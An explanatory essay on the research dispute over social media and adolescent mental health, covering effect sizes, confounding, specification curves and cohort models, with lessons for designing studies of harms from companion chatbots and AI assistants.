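# What the dispute over social media and youth mental health teaches about studying chatbot harms

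## What the dispute is about and how such effects are measured

Around 2012, smartphones put social media within constant reach of most teenagers in rich countries. Over the following years, surveys in the United States and many other Western countries recorded more depression, anxiety and loneliness among young people. For about a decade, researchers have argued over whether constant access to social media caused any of that increase, and whether social media harms the teenagers who use it today.

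Researchers still disagree about the evidence. In *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, Haidt and Rausch wrote of "overwhelming evidence" of direct harms such as cyberbullying and sextortion (blackmail with intimate images), and "compelling evidence" of indirect harms such as depression and anxiety. A month earlier, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson looked at much the same research in *There is no evidence that social media harms children's mental health* (2026), written for The Spectator Australia. He concluded that most studies find either no link with mental illness or effects so small that they are "practically meaningless". In June the UK government announced a social media ban for under-16s, and BMJ Group's *The UK's social media ban is a gamble* described the evidence as "settled or barely there at all", depending on whom one asks.

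### The parties

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University and author of the 2024 book *The Anxious Generation*, and his NYU colleague Zachary Rausch argue that heavy social media use causes depression and anxiety, especially in girls. They also argue that the move of teenage social life onto the platforms was a major cause of the decline in teenage mental health in the 2010s. Jean Twenge, a psychologist who has published with Haidt, argues that the link looks weak only when analysts combine data on girls with data on boys, and social media with all other screen use.

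Their critics do not all agree with one another. Ferguson goes furthest. In *There Is No Evidence That Time Spent on Social Media Is Correlated* (2024), Ferguson, Kaye and colleagues pooled 46 studies and concluded that current research cannot support claims of harm to young people's mental health. Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist, reported "a mix of no, small and mixed associations" in *The great rewiring* (2024), her review of Haidt's book for *Nature*. She argued that where a link does appear over time, it is because teenagers who are already struggling use the platforms more, or differently.

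Andrew Przybylski of the Oxford Internet Institute puts more of the blame on the research itself. *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), argues that crude measures and weak designs have misled the field, and that whatever effect remains after accounting for young people's circumstances is too weak to justify broad policy changes. Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, is closer to agnostic. She led a review for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children* (2026) reports a small but consistent correlation between time on social media and poor mental health, but calls researchers' ability to say whether one causes the other "poor".

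Several economists have used experiments to study social media's effects. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and their colleagues paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for a time. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges as a natural experiment, in which an outside event takes the place of random assignment. To the extent that these economists agree, they think the platforms have a causal effect on how people feel, and that the effect is modest for an individual who quits for a few weeks.

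### Two questions

Haidt and Rausch think that part of the dispute comes from conflating two questions. The first, the product safety question, is whether social media is reasonably safe for adolescents now. They consider a product safe if ordinary use neither substantially raises a young person's risk of mental health problems nor regularly exposes them to serious direct harm. They estimate that ordinary use among American teenagers averages nearly five hours a day, including YouTube. The second, the historical trends question, is whether the spread of social media in the early 2010s was a major contributing cause of the rise in adolescent depression, anxiety and self-harm that followed.

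A product can be unsafe while barely changing national rates of illness. Suppose an app doubles the risk of depression, from 10% to 20%, in the 2% of teenagers who are most sensitive to it, and has no effect on the rest. Most parents would call that app dangerous, but the national rate of teenage depression would rise only from 10% to 10.2%.

Haidt and Rausch accept that surveys and experiments run today cannot, by themselves, establish what caused a trend that began more than ten years ago. Other things changed in the same period. In *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation* (2026), Odgers notes that parental deaths from drug overdoses and firearms in the United States more than doubled between 2011 and 2021. She ranks violence, school pressures and economic hardship above social media as predictors of poor mental health.

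Doubt about whether social media caused past trends in youth mental health doesn't show that the product is safe, either. Haidt and Rausch accuse Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, of treating such doubt as evidence of safety before the US Senate in 2024. He cited a report by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine, which found that research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescent health at the population level. The same report has a long chapter on harms to individual users.

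The two answers can also differ because social media can affect teenagers who don't use it. When nearly all teenagers moved their social lives online, they also spent less time together in person, and the few who never opened an account would have lost that time too. A comparison of users with non-users would miss this loss because both groups suffered it. So the historical effect could be large even if one teenager who quits today, while all her friends stay, gains very little or ends up lonelier.

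After separating the two questions, Haidt and Rausch try to use the answer to one to answer the other. They estimate that social media harms more than ten million American adolescents a year, and argue that harm on this scale makes a historical role likely. It does make one more plausible, but the estimate counts only people harmed, while the national rate of depression also reflects anyone the platforms helped and those who would have become depressed anyway. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues also note, in their *Executive summary* (2026) to the World Happiness Report, that outside North America and Western Europe young people's happiness has not fallen relative to adults', although social media is just as common there. This does not refute Haidt and Rausch, whose claim is mainly about Western countries, but it does mean that social media cannot be the whole explanation.

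The two camps are closer on some of these questions than their headlines suggest. Odgers objects most sharply to the historical claim of an "epidemic" of mental illness. She does not deny that there are harms online, and in her 2024 review she called for considerable reforms to the platforms. Her dispute with Haidt about the product itself is over its average effect, that is, whether hours on social media make teenagers in general more depressed. DSIT also separates the average impact on all children from severe harms to particular children, such as sexual exploitation. Nearly all the statistics in this dispute are about the average effect.

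### How researchers measure an effect

In a hypothetical town, all 1,000 fifteen-year-olds fill out a questionnaire about low mood, on which higher scores mean lower mood. The 500 heavy users of social media average 13 points and the 500 light users average 11.

Whether a gap of 2 points is big depends on how much teenagers differ from one another anyway. The standard deviation (SD) is the usual measure of that spread. Say it is 5 points in each group; if the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of each group then lie within 5 points of their group's average. The effect size, written *d*, is the gap in units of SD:

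*d* = (13 − 11) / 5 = 0.4

Expressing the gap this way lets researchers compare studies that used different questionnaires. Some studies report *g*, which is *d* with a correction for small samples. With a *d* of 0.4, the two groups' scores still overlap a great deal. If you pick one heavy user and one light user at random, the heavy user will have the worse score about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

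Correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two things vary together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. For two groups of equal size, *r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 4), so the correlation between heavy use and low mood in this town is about 0.2.

None of this shows that social media lowered anyone's mood. Suppose that half the heavy users live in homes with a lot of conflict, but only a quarter of the light users do, and that conflict adds 4 points to a teenager's score whatever they do online. The averages would then look like this:

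| Average low-mood score | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| High-conflict homes | 15 | 14 |
| Calm homes | 11 | 10 |
| All homes | 13 | 11 |

Within each kind of home, the gap is only 1 point, or 0.2 SD. Half of the original difference came from confounding by a third factor, family conflict, which was associated with both heavy use and low mood. Researchers can adjust for the confounders they thought to measure, but any others still affect the result.

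Even the remaining point might reflect reverse causation, with teenagers scrolling more because they feel low. Mansfield and colleagues think this likely happens, alongside any effect of scrolling on mood. Following the same teenagers for several years helps to establish whether the scrolling or the low mood came first, though a third factor can still cause both.

Random assignment deals with both problems. The town takes 200 heavy users and tosses a coin for each. Those who get heads cut down to one hour a day for four weeks, and those who get tails carry on as before. Because the coin toss doesn't depend on family conflict or mood, the two groups will be alike on average at the start, apart from luck. If the group that cut down ends up 1 point better off than the other, the town has a causal estimate of 0.2 SD.

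With only 100 people in each group, luck still affects the result, and a confidence interval shows how much. For this trial the 95% interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.48 SD. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. The result is compatible with no benefit, and also with one more than twice the estimate. A newspaper report that cutting down "had no significant effect" would therefore not be proof that it had none. With 1,000 people in each group and the same average gain, the interval would narrow to between 0.11 and 0.29 SD.

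The town has estimated how limiting social media to one hour a day for four weeks affects low mood in heavy-using fifteen-year-olds, compared with carrying on as usual. Most of their friends carry on as usual in both cases. Statisticians call the effect being estimated the estimand, and defining it means specifying the change in use, the people, the duration, the outcome and the comparison. The effect of opening a first account at eleven is a different estimand, and so is the effect of a national ban, under which the friends would leave as well. Two trials with different estimands can report different numbers and both be right.

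The only complaint both camps share is that studies use categories that are too vague or too broad. Mansfield and colleagues object to studies of vaguely defined "screen-time" and "mental health". Haidt and Rausch object to "blending", which they say hides a real effect by averaging over girls and boys, social media and other screens, and depression and general contentment. The two camps expect opposite results from more precise studies. Experiments have hardly tested the effect that matters most to parents. DSIT's reviewers found no experiment that had reduced social media use among healthy adolescents to see whether their mental health improved. Claims about what would happen to ordinary teenagers therefore rely on trials with other people, many of them university students.

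### Why this bears on chatbots

Conversational AI is now going through the same sequence faster. Mansfield and colleagues cite a 2023 report from the British regulator Ofcom, in which four in five UK teenagers aged 13 to 17 and two in five children aged 7 to 12 were using generative AI, a faster uptake than social media's. People have also sued without waiting for research. Platformer's March 2025 column *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* describes a 2024 lawsuit in which the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida alleged that the chatbot maker Character.AI was to blame for his suicide. Masiello, whose firm advises AI companies, reports in *We Need a New Kind of Research for the AI Generation* (2025) that by that autumn the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry and some legislators were proposing to bar minors from conversational chatbots altogether.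 Yet when DSIT's reviewers looked for systematic reviews of how time on AI chat applications affects adolescents' mental health, they found none.

The first studies of chatbots' effects use the same designs as social media research and share some of its problems. Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab surveyed ChatGPT users about their feelings and compared the answers with their conversations. They also ran a four-week trial with 981 people. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, just as unhappy teenagers may scroll more, and a survey of users cannot easily distinguish this from chatbots making people lonely. Mansfield and colleagues expect self-reported hours to be an even worse measure for AI than for social media, because AI will be built into so many other products at home and at school.

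Chatbots should be easier to study than social networks in one respect. Masiello notes that a researcher can test a chatbot on one person without involving that person's friends, which is hardly possible with a social network.

"Chatbot" covers two different kinds of product. A companion chatbot is used or designed mainly for company, emotional support or role-play. Examples include Character.AI, Replika and Nomi; Replika has used the phrase "AI soulmate" in its advertising. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, is a general-purpose product that people use mostly for practical tasks. The categories overlap, since some people have fallen in love with ChatGPT, but the distinction matters because studies of the two estimate different effects. A trial in which adults ask ChatGPT for recipes and help with spreadsheets is a poor guide to what happens to a lonely fifteen-year-old who talks to a Replika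 partner every night.

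## The 2019 study that compared screen time with eating potatoes: how large is a small effect?

In January 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski published an analysis of survey answers from 355,358 teenagers. They concluded that digital technology use explains at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being, and that eating potatoes is linked to well-being nearly as strongly. Jonathan Haidt admits in After Babel's *Social Media is a Major Cause of the Mental Illness Epidemic* (2023) that the study made him doubt his position when he first read it, and complains that journalists who play down the harms of social media usually link to it.

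The answers came from three surveys, which Orben describes in *Improving Transparency* (2019), the chapter of her doctoral thesis based on the study. Two are American: the Youth Risk Behavior Survey (74,814 teenagers) and Monitoring the Future (268,672). The third, the UK's Millennium Cohort Study, follows children born around 2000 and provided answers from 11,872 teenagers aged 13 to 15, as well as ratings by their parents or carers. Jean Twenge and colleagues had already used the American surveys to link screens with declining well-being. Orben started the project after criticising their paper on her blog.

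She worried that such surveys leave researchers too much choice. Monitoring the Future has 13 usable questions on depression, happiness and self-esteem, and 11 on technology. Different teams built their "depression" and "self-esteem" scores from different subsets of the same questions. A researcher who tries several combinations and publishes one can find a link or find none, without doing anything dishonest.

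### Building a specification curve

The remedy that Orben and Przybylski used, specification curve analysis, is to run every defensible analysis and publish all the results. A specification is one complete set of choices. The Youth Risk survey shows how quickly they multiply:

- Five questions about hopelessness and suicide can form 31 different combinations.
- A researcher can score each combination in two ways, by averaging the answers or by marking anyone who reported at least one problem.
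- Technology use can mean electronic devices, television or the average of the two.
- The analysis can include control variables or leave them out.

That makes 31 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 372 specifications. The same kind of count gives 40,966 for Monitoring the Future and about 604 million for the Millennium Cohort. Orben and Przybylski ran 20,004 of the Millennium Cohort specifications.

Each specification produces a standardised coefficient, β, which is the number of SDs by which well-being differs between teenagers who are one SD apart in technology use. Without controls, β equals the correlation *r*. The curve plots the coefficients from most negative to most positive, and a panel underneath marks the analysis choices behind each one, so that a reader can see which choices change β. The median β is the main result.

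Orben and Przybylski tested whether chance could explain the medians by removing the estimated link from the data, drawing 500 random resamples and recalculating the curve for each. No resample in any of the three surveys produced a median as large as the real one.

| Survey and choice of analysis | Median β |
|---|---|
| Youth Risk, all specifications | −0.035 |
| Youth Risk, electronic devices only | −0.071 |
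| Monitoring the Future, all specifications | −0.005 |
| Monitoring the Future, social media only | −0.031 |
| Millennium Cohort, all specifications | −0.032 |
| Millennium Cohort, social media only | −0.056 |
| Millennium Cohort, teenagers' own ratings | −0.046 |
| Millennium Cohort, parents' ratings | about 0 |
| Millennium Cohort, without controls | −0.068 |
| Millennium Cohort, with controls | −0.005 |

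Orben and Przybylski arrived at the famous 0.4% by calculating the variation explained in each specification separately and then taking the median for the Millennium Cohort. Squaring any of the headline median βs gives a different figure (−0.032 squared is only 0.1%), because positive and negative links cancel out in a median β but not once they are squared. An explained variation of 0.4% corresponds to a typical link of about 0.06, in either direction.

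The curve also shows where earlier results rank. The combination of questions that Twenge's team chose in 2017 for social media in Monitoring the Future fell at the 12th percentile, among the more negative results available, while their choice for reading news online was close to the middle.

### Potatoes, glasses and arrests

To put these numbers in context, Orben and Przybylski built curves for other things the surveys recorded. In the Youth Risk survey, on the measure they used for this comparison, the median β was −0.049 for technology use, −0.042 for eating potatoes, −0.066 for having asthma and −0.212 for being bullied. In the Millennium Cohort, wearing glasses (−0.061) had a stronger negative link with well-being than technology use (−0.042). Eating breakfast had a positive link more than three times as large as the negative link for technology use.

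The same Millennium Cohort results could have supported a headline that screen time is as bad as getting arrested. Having been arrested had a median β of −0.041, and binge drinking −0.043.

A parent can't learn much from either comparison, because β depends on how common something is as well as how bad it is. For a yes-or-no variable, β is roughly the gap between the two groups in SDs, multiplied by √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of people in the "yes" group. A β of −0.041 for having been arrested would mean that the arrested teenagers scored about 0.3 SD worse than the rest if 2% had been arrested, but only 0.08 SD worse if half had.

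The potato comparison is more useful as a gauge of how strongly two things can correlate when neither affects the other. Nobody has a serious theory of how eating potatoes would make teenagers unhappy, but the two are correlated, presumably because potato eating varies with income, region or family habits. A correlation of similar size between screen time and well-being could arise in the same way.

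Orben and Przybylski concluded in the published paper that the effects "are too small to warrant policy change". In her thesis chapter, Orben wrote more cautiously that they are "probably too small". She also cautions that the analysis can't settle whether technology affects well-being at all. On the day of publication, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said the study could measure only how long teenagers used technology, not what they did on it or at what time of day.

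### The same surveys, with girls and social media picked out

Twenge, Haidt and colleagues responded in the same journal with *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020). According to Haidt's summary, Orben and Przybylski had made six analytical choices that were each defensible but together shrank the association, such as counting television and every other screen as digital media and pooling boys with girls. In their reply, Orben and Przybylski included a figure comparing technology use with listening to music. In the Monitoring the Future survey, music's negative association with well-being was more than 30 times as strong as technology's, which is awkward for anyone who interprets such associations as harm.

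Haidt, Twenge and two other researchers then reran the specification curves. With the original choices, they reproduced the original result, equivalent to correlations below 0.05. When they looked only at girls and social media, the correlation was about 0.20. In the Millennium Cohort, poor mental health was more closely linked to social media use than to binge drinking or marijuana use, but less closely than to lack of sleep.

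Haidt's team also removed Orben and Przybylski's controls for how close teenagers felt to their parents and how they felt about school. The team saw these as possible mediators, meaning steps through which social media might do its harm. If scrolling makes a girl withdraw from her parents and the withdrawal makes her depressed, then comparing only girls who are equally close to their parents hides part of the harm.

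Tom Metherell (2023), in *On the 'overwhelming evidence' for social media destroying kids' brains*, pointed out how much the result depends on the decision to drop those controls. With the original controls, the coefficient for girls and social media was −0.01 instead of −0.20. Metherell, who had worked in Orben's lab for a few months in 2021, objected that Haidt's team gave no evidence that the dropped variables were mediators. He has a point, particularly about parents' own psychological distress, which he lists among those variables and which is more likely to be a cause of a girl's social media use than a result of it.

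This doesn't make −0.01 the right answer. Closeness to parents could be a confounder for one girl and a mediator for another, and a survey taken at one moment can't separate the two. If researchers don't control for closeness, they attribute to social media some of the harm done by unhappy homes, but if they do, they may miss some of the harm done by social media. The choice of controls matters more than the restriction to girls and social media, which gets most of the attention in this argument.

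An independent reanalysis, *Specification Analysis for Technology Use and Teenager Well-Being* (Semken and Rossell, 2022), showed that the median of a specification curve can mislead because it gives regressions that omit an important confounder the same weight as those that include it. In simulated surveys where the true effect was zero, the regression with the confounder gave about 0, the one without it gave about 1, and the median was about 0.5. The usual significance test detected an effect in all 100 simulated surveys. Something similar happened in the Millennium Cohort, where the headline estimate of −0.032 fell between −0.005 with controls and −0.068 without. If the controls belong in the analysis, the headline estimate overstated the negative association.

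A median can also hide links that point in opposite directions. Semken and Rossell reanalysed the Youth Risk and Millennium Cohort data with a method that weights each set of controls by how well the data support it, and they reported results separately for each technology and outcome. In the British data, teenagers who used social media for seven or more hours a day had 2.72 times the odds of self-reported depressive symptoms compared with those who used none (95% interval 1.92 to 3.85). If 10% of non-users had such symptoms, about 23% of the heavy users would. But by their parents' reports, the heavy users had about half the non-users' odds of serious difficulties overall.

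Semken and Rossell's candidate controls included closeness to parents, motivation at school and the main carer's psychological distress, so the link with self-reported depression doesn't come from leaving those out. But the results depend on whether researchers ask teenagers or their parents. Parents may miss depression that a teenager keeps to herself, and sociable children, who have fewer problems with their peers, may also be online more. Or teenagers in a low mood may answer every question more negatively, including how much time they waste on their phones. Semken and Rossell don't claim to have found a causal effect.

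The gender gap is less uniform than Haidt's argument suggests. Semken and Rossell found a stronger link with depression and low self-esteem in girls when they used the full scores, but could not detect a gender difference after splitting teenagers at a cut-off score. *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents*, a study of the British SCAMP cohort, reports a stronger link in girls for depressive symptoms but no gender difference for anxiety.

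The survey questions also limit how far anyone can separate these data. The Youth Risk survey put Xbox, texting, YouTube and Instagram into a single question, so no reanalysis can isolate social media use. The Millennium Cohort does have a social media question, which *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* reproduces, but its examples are Facebook, Twitter and WhatsApp, so an evening spent messaging a cousin counts the same as an evening spent looking at strangers' selfies.

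### Blended and unblended averages

The same thing happened when Jeff Hancock of Stanford University and colleagues combined 226 studies in a 2022 meta-analysis. They found a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and overall well-being. As Haidt and Rausch point out, that measure mixed depression and anxiety with life satisfaction, a sense of purpose and social well-being. The correlation was 0.13 for depression alone and 0.18 for anxiety.

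These results don't contradict one another. A product could leave people both more anxious and better connected, and an average of the two effects would be near zero. Someone who wants to know about anxiety should look at the result for anxiety rather than the average.

Przybylski has answered the charge of "blending" in defence of other work. In *Where Science Meets Discourse*, Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) respond to critics of three international studies of internet and Facebook use. They say that they estimated associations country by country, analysed the technologies separately, and never set out to study teenage girls' use of social media. That is a reasonable defence, but it also means that nobody should cite the studies as evidence about teenage girls on Instagram.

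Some of the opponents have moved closer on the size of the raw correlation. In a 2020 review of reviews, Orben put the correlation between social media use and well-being at between −0.10 and −0.15. Haidt welcomed this as a convergence, and argues that the correlation for girls must be stronger. Not everyone has converged. *Like this meta-analysis* (2021), by Christopher Ferguson and colleagues, pooled 33 studies and concluded that screen media, including social media, play little role in mental health problems.

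### From correlations to cases

Correlations, shares of variation and relative risks can describe the same data and give very different impressions. In the table below, *d* is the gap between two equal-sized groups of heavier and lighter users. The last column shows how many teenagers in 1,000 would be above a clinical cut-off if everyone's use rose by one SD and the whole correlation were causal. The calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that 100 in 1,000 are above the cut-off before the rise.

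| Correlation (*r*) | Variation explained | *d* | Above the cut-off, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (Hancock, overall well-being) | 0.01% | 0.02 | 102 |
| 0.06 (the 2019 study's 0.4%) | 0.4% | 0.13 | 111 |
| 0.13 (Hancock, depression) | 1.7% | 0.26 | 125 |
| 0.18 (Hancock, anxiety) | 3.2% | 0.37 | 135 |
| 0.20 (Haidt's team, girls) | 4% | 0.41 | 140 |

The choice of unit strongly affects how large an effect seems. Going from 0.06 to 0.20 roughly triples the correlation but multiplies the variation explained by about ten. An effect that "explains 0.4% of the variation" sounds negligible, but a health department might care about it if it were described as raising the share above the cut-off from 10% to 11%.

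Relative risks make the link sound larger again. Haidt and Rausch cite an analysis of 10,904 fourteen-year-olds in the Millennium Cohort Study, which Orben and Przybylski also used. Girls who spent five or more hours a day on social media were 2.65 times as likely to be depressed as girls who spent less than one. The corresponding figure was 2.45 for sleeping too little, 2.56 for online harassment and 1.22 for poverty.

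A relative risk of 2.65 can come from a dataset known for tiny correlations because it compares only the heavy and light users, while a correlation takes in everyone. Suppose 15% of light users are depressed. Then about 40% of heavy users are, which on a bell curve puts their average 0.78 SD worse. If a quarter of girls are light users, a quarter are heavy users and the rest fall halfway between, the correlation across all girls is about 0.26, and social media use "explains" 7% of the variation. That correlation is somewhat above the 0.20 that Haidt's team found for girls, but it sounds much less startling than "2.65 times as likely".

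Some researchers report cases directly. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, which followed 1,195 young people in Melbourne, describes "a small increase" in the risk of high depressive symptoms a year later among those who used social media for more than two hours a day. They had 6.3 more cases per 100 teenagers than those who used it for less than an hour (95% interval 2.7 to 9.9). That is about one extra case in every 16 teenagers, which parents might not call small.

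### Does scale rescue a small effect?

Haidt argues that small correlations can matter when they apply to a large population. He points out that calcium intake correlates with bone mass at only 0.08 in premenopausal women, and childhood lead exposure with adult IQ at 0.11. Both are enough to justify public health measures. If the 2019 study's correlation of 0.06 were entirely causal, raising technology use by one standard deviation would put about 11,000 more teenagers in every million above the cut-off. With a correlation of 0.20, the increase would be 40,000.

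This arithmetic is right, and it shows that an effect of 0.06 is not necessarily too small to matter. But multiplying an effect by a large population also multiplies any bias in it. Wearing glasses had a link of the same size in the Millennium Cohort, but multiplying that by the number of teenagers would not show how many cases of depression glasses cause. Other evidence shows that lead damages the brain, so we can use the size of the correlation to estimate how much harm to expect. We don't yet know whether the correlation for screens reflects any harm.

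Haidt adds that small effects build up over years of use. They may, but many of the teenagers in these surveys had been using screens for years, so their answers should already reflect some of that build-up.

The small correlations that sceptics sometimes dismiss as noise are not due to sampling error. A typical Youth Risk specification includes about 62,000 teenagers, which gives a standard error of 0.004 and puts the median of −0.035 almost nine standard errors from zero. But with such precision, nearly any link is statistically significant, including the faint ones that appear in most self-report surveys. A larger sample also doesn't reduce confounding. *Social media and youth mental health* (2024) uses simulations and specification curves to show that models which ignore confounders can bias conclusions about the harm.

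Poor measurement can also make a real link look weaker than it is. If only half of the variation in reported hours reflects true differences in use, and 80% of the variation in mood scores reflects true differences in mood, a true correlation of 0.10 would appear in the survey as about 0.06. Orben acknowledges that unreliable reports of screen time may have weakened her results.

So the 0.06 could be too low because of careless answers and blended categories, or too high because of family circumstances and gloomy respondents. We could not find out which by giving the same questionnaire to more teenagers.

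### An average of 0.06, or 0.6 in one person in ten

An average effect of 0.06 SD could mean that one teenager in ten gets worse by 0.6 SD while the other nine feel no effect. Suppose a town has 1,000 teenagers, 100 of whom start above the cut-off. That number would rise to 111 if every teenager got worse by 0.06 SD, and to about 115 if the effect were concentrated in one in ten. The difference would be hard to detect in national statistics, but the 100 affected teenagers' risk of being above the cut-off would rise from 10% to 25%.

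Ine Beyens, Patti Valkenburg and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam have looked for such differences by questioning the same teenagers many times. In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (2020), they asked teenagers about their social media use and mood six times a day for a week. After passive use, such as scrolling through other people's posts, 46% tended to feel better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. Their follow-up, *Social media use and adolescents' self-esteem* (2021), tracked 387 teenagers for three weeks. Social media had little or no effect on self-esteem for 88% of them, a positive effect for 4% and a negative effect for 8%. The most negative effect was about −0.2.

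These studies make it hard to treat the average teenager as representative, but they don't establish that one in ten suffers serious harm. A dip in mood or self-esteem a few hours after scrolling is much less serious than depression. A week of questionnaires also gives an imprecise estimate for any one person, so some of the 10% were probably just having a bad week. Teenagers who felt worse may also have been scrolling because their day was going badly.

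### What a chatbot study should fix beforehand

Most of the argument over the 2019 study was about choices that researchers made after the data existed. Researchers studying chatbots can make these choices in advance, for example through a Registered Report, in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers know the results. Luisa Fassi, Amanda Ferguson and colleagues (2025), including Orben and Przybylski, did this in *Social media use in adolescents with and without mental health conditions*, a study of 3,340 young people in the UK that used diagnoses by clinical raters. As the researchers had predicted, adolescents with a mental health condition reported spending more time on social media than those without one and were less happy with the number of friends they had online.

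The outcome needs to be specific. A companion chatbot might comfort people while leaving them with fewer friends, so a study that averages loneliness, depression, life satisfaction and feeling supported could easily cancel out opposite effects and repeat Hancock's 0.01. The plan should also specify who will rate the outcome, because parents and teenagers disagreed so much in the Millennium Cohort. For a survey, it should list the controls and the reason for each. Loneliness is likely to be as difficult a control in chatbot studies as closeness to parents was in social media studies.

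Researchers should also state the smallest effect that would matter, preferably as a number of cases. Takshashila's *Are Social Media ruining our lives?* describes a review of social media research that used a correlation of 0.20 as its benchmark and concluded that the evidence did not support dramatic claims. Hancock's 0.13 for depression would have met a benchmark of 0.10. If one more person in 100 above a clinical cut-off is enough to matter, a study has to be able to detect an effect of about 0.06 SD. A randomised trial would need about 4,400 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, compared with about 400 in each group for an effect of 0.2 SD.

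Who is recruited can change those numbers more than anything else. If the whole effect falls on one person in ten, at 0.6 SD each, a trial that recruits from the general public still needs 4,400 people per group. If researchers could identify the affected people in advance and recruit only them, they would need 44 per group.

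## Following the same teenagers for years: which comes first?

In a cohort study, researchers question the same teenagers every year or so, which helps rule out reverse causation. If a girl's mood was fine at 12, her social media use rose at 13 and her mood fell at 14, her low mood at 14 can't have caused the rise in use at 13.

Something else may have caused both. Suppose her parents' marriage starts to break down when she is 13. She might turn to her phone within weeks, while depression takes another year to develop. The scrolling would then come first without having caused the depression.

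*The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, the Melbourne study, used a causal diagram, a map of what the researchers believed caused what, to decide what to adjust for. A diagram makes the assumptions easier to criticise, but it doesn't remove unmeasured confounders. Even *Does Social Media Use Increase Depressive Symptoms?*, a 2021 review that argues for reverse causation, concedes that longitudinal studies alone can't establish a cause. When economists compared survey methods with a randomised experiment on Facebook, the survey estimates differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions.

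### Two ways to analyse the same answers

The standard tool is the cross-lagged panel model. Leaving out the error terms, it consists of two equations:

Depression next year = *a* × depression this year + *b* × use this year

Use next year = *c* × use this year + *d* × depression this year

The forward path, *b*, measures whether, among teenagers who are equally depressed this year, the heavier users are more depressed next year. The reverse path, *d*, measures whether, among teenagers who use social media equally this year, the more depressed ones use it more next year.

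The weakness is that two teenagers with the same score this year may differ in other ways. In an invented example, four teenagers' social media use has no effect on their mood. Two of them, Ada and Ben, live in high-conflict homes, which raises both their use and their low-mood scores.

| | Usual hours | Hours in year 1 | Usual score | Score in year 1 | Score in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
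| Ada | 4 | 5 | 14 | 16 | 14 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 14 | 12 | 14 |
| Cleo | 2 | 3 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Dan | 2 | 1 | 10 | 12 | 10 |

Ben and Dan both score 12 in year 1, but Ben spends two more hours a day on social media. A year later Ben scores 14 and Dan scores 10. The cross-lagged model treats the boys as starting from the same level, so it attributes part of the later gap to Ben's extra time on social media. Across all four teenagers, it gives a forward path of 0.67 points per hour. But year 1 was a good year for Ben and a bad one for Dan, and both scores then returned to normal.

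The random-intercept version of the model splits each answer into the person's usual level and that year's departure from it, then applies the same two equations to the departures. In year 1, Ada and Cleo used social media an hour more than usual, and Ben and Dan an hour less. In year 2 all four were back at their usual mood, so the forward path is zero. Real data don't include people's usual levels, so the model has to estimate them from repeated answers, which takes at least three waves.

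The two approaches also give different results in real data. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms* (Puukko, Hietajärvi and colleagues, 2020) describes an eight-year study by Coyne and colleagues. Teenagers in that study who spent more time on social networks were more depressed than other teenagers, but there was no such link when a teenager's own use rose above its usual level.

The within-person estimate can still differ from the true effect. It removes only confounders that stay the same over time, so a divorce or a change of school can still bias it. It can also leave out some real harm. If a girl spends five hours on TikTok every night from 12 to 16 and is unhappier throughout because of it, her unhappiness becomes part of her usual level, and the estimate won't include it. The model estimates the effect of a temporary rise in use, while Haidt's main worry is years of heavy use.

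### What the cohorts found

The largest within-person analyses use the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which began enrolling about 11,800 American children aged 9 and 10 in 2016. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Otmar and colleagues, 2025) analysed its first four annual waves. The children reported their own hours, and their caregivers rated their depressive symptoms. When a child's use in year 2 was one SD above the level expected for that child, symptoms in year 3 were 0.09 SD higher (95% interval 0.04 to 0.14). The corresponding estimate was 0.07 from year 1 to year 2, and 0.03 from baseline to year 1, where the interval included zero. Depressive symptoms did not predict later use at any point.

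By the benchmarks Nagata's team used, 0.09 is a medium-sized cross-lagged effect, but it is small in points. The depression score averaged 1.7 that year, with an SD of 2.5, so the effect is less than a quarter of a point.

The children's age also affects how to interpret the result. They averaged seven minutes of social media a day at the start and 73 minutes three years later, so for many of them a rise in use must have meant starting to use social media. A child who joins at 11 may be going through puberty early or making older friends, and the model can't remove the effects of changes like those.

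Jason Nagata, who led that study, and his colleagues have since followed the cohort into the middle teens. *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike* (Dolan, 2026) describes their study in *Pediatrics*, which covers 11,279 adolescents over five annual waves, starting at an average age of 12. This time the researchers measured compulsive use instead of hours. In mid-adolescence, a rise in either compulsive use or depressive symptoms tended to predict a rise in the other a year later, particularly among girls. The researchers found no such cycle for anxiety.

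In the same cohort, depression did not predict later hours of use between the ages of about 9 and 13, but it did predict later compulsive use in the middle teens. Either the older age or the different measure could explain the change.

Other cohorts are less favourable to the forward path, at least for hours and frequency:

- Nagata and colleagues cite an Australian study of 10- to 17-year-olds, with data from 2013 to 2015, in which a within-person model found no link in either direction.
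- They also cite a Dutch study of teenagers aged about 13. Problematic use predicted worse mental health a year later, but how often the teenagers viewed posts or sent messages predicted nothing.
- Pedro (2026), in *Social media and young people's mental health*, describes a Swedish study that followed more than 3,000 young people for five years. Time on social media did not predict later mental health once the researchers accounted for differences at the start.
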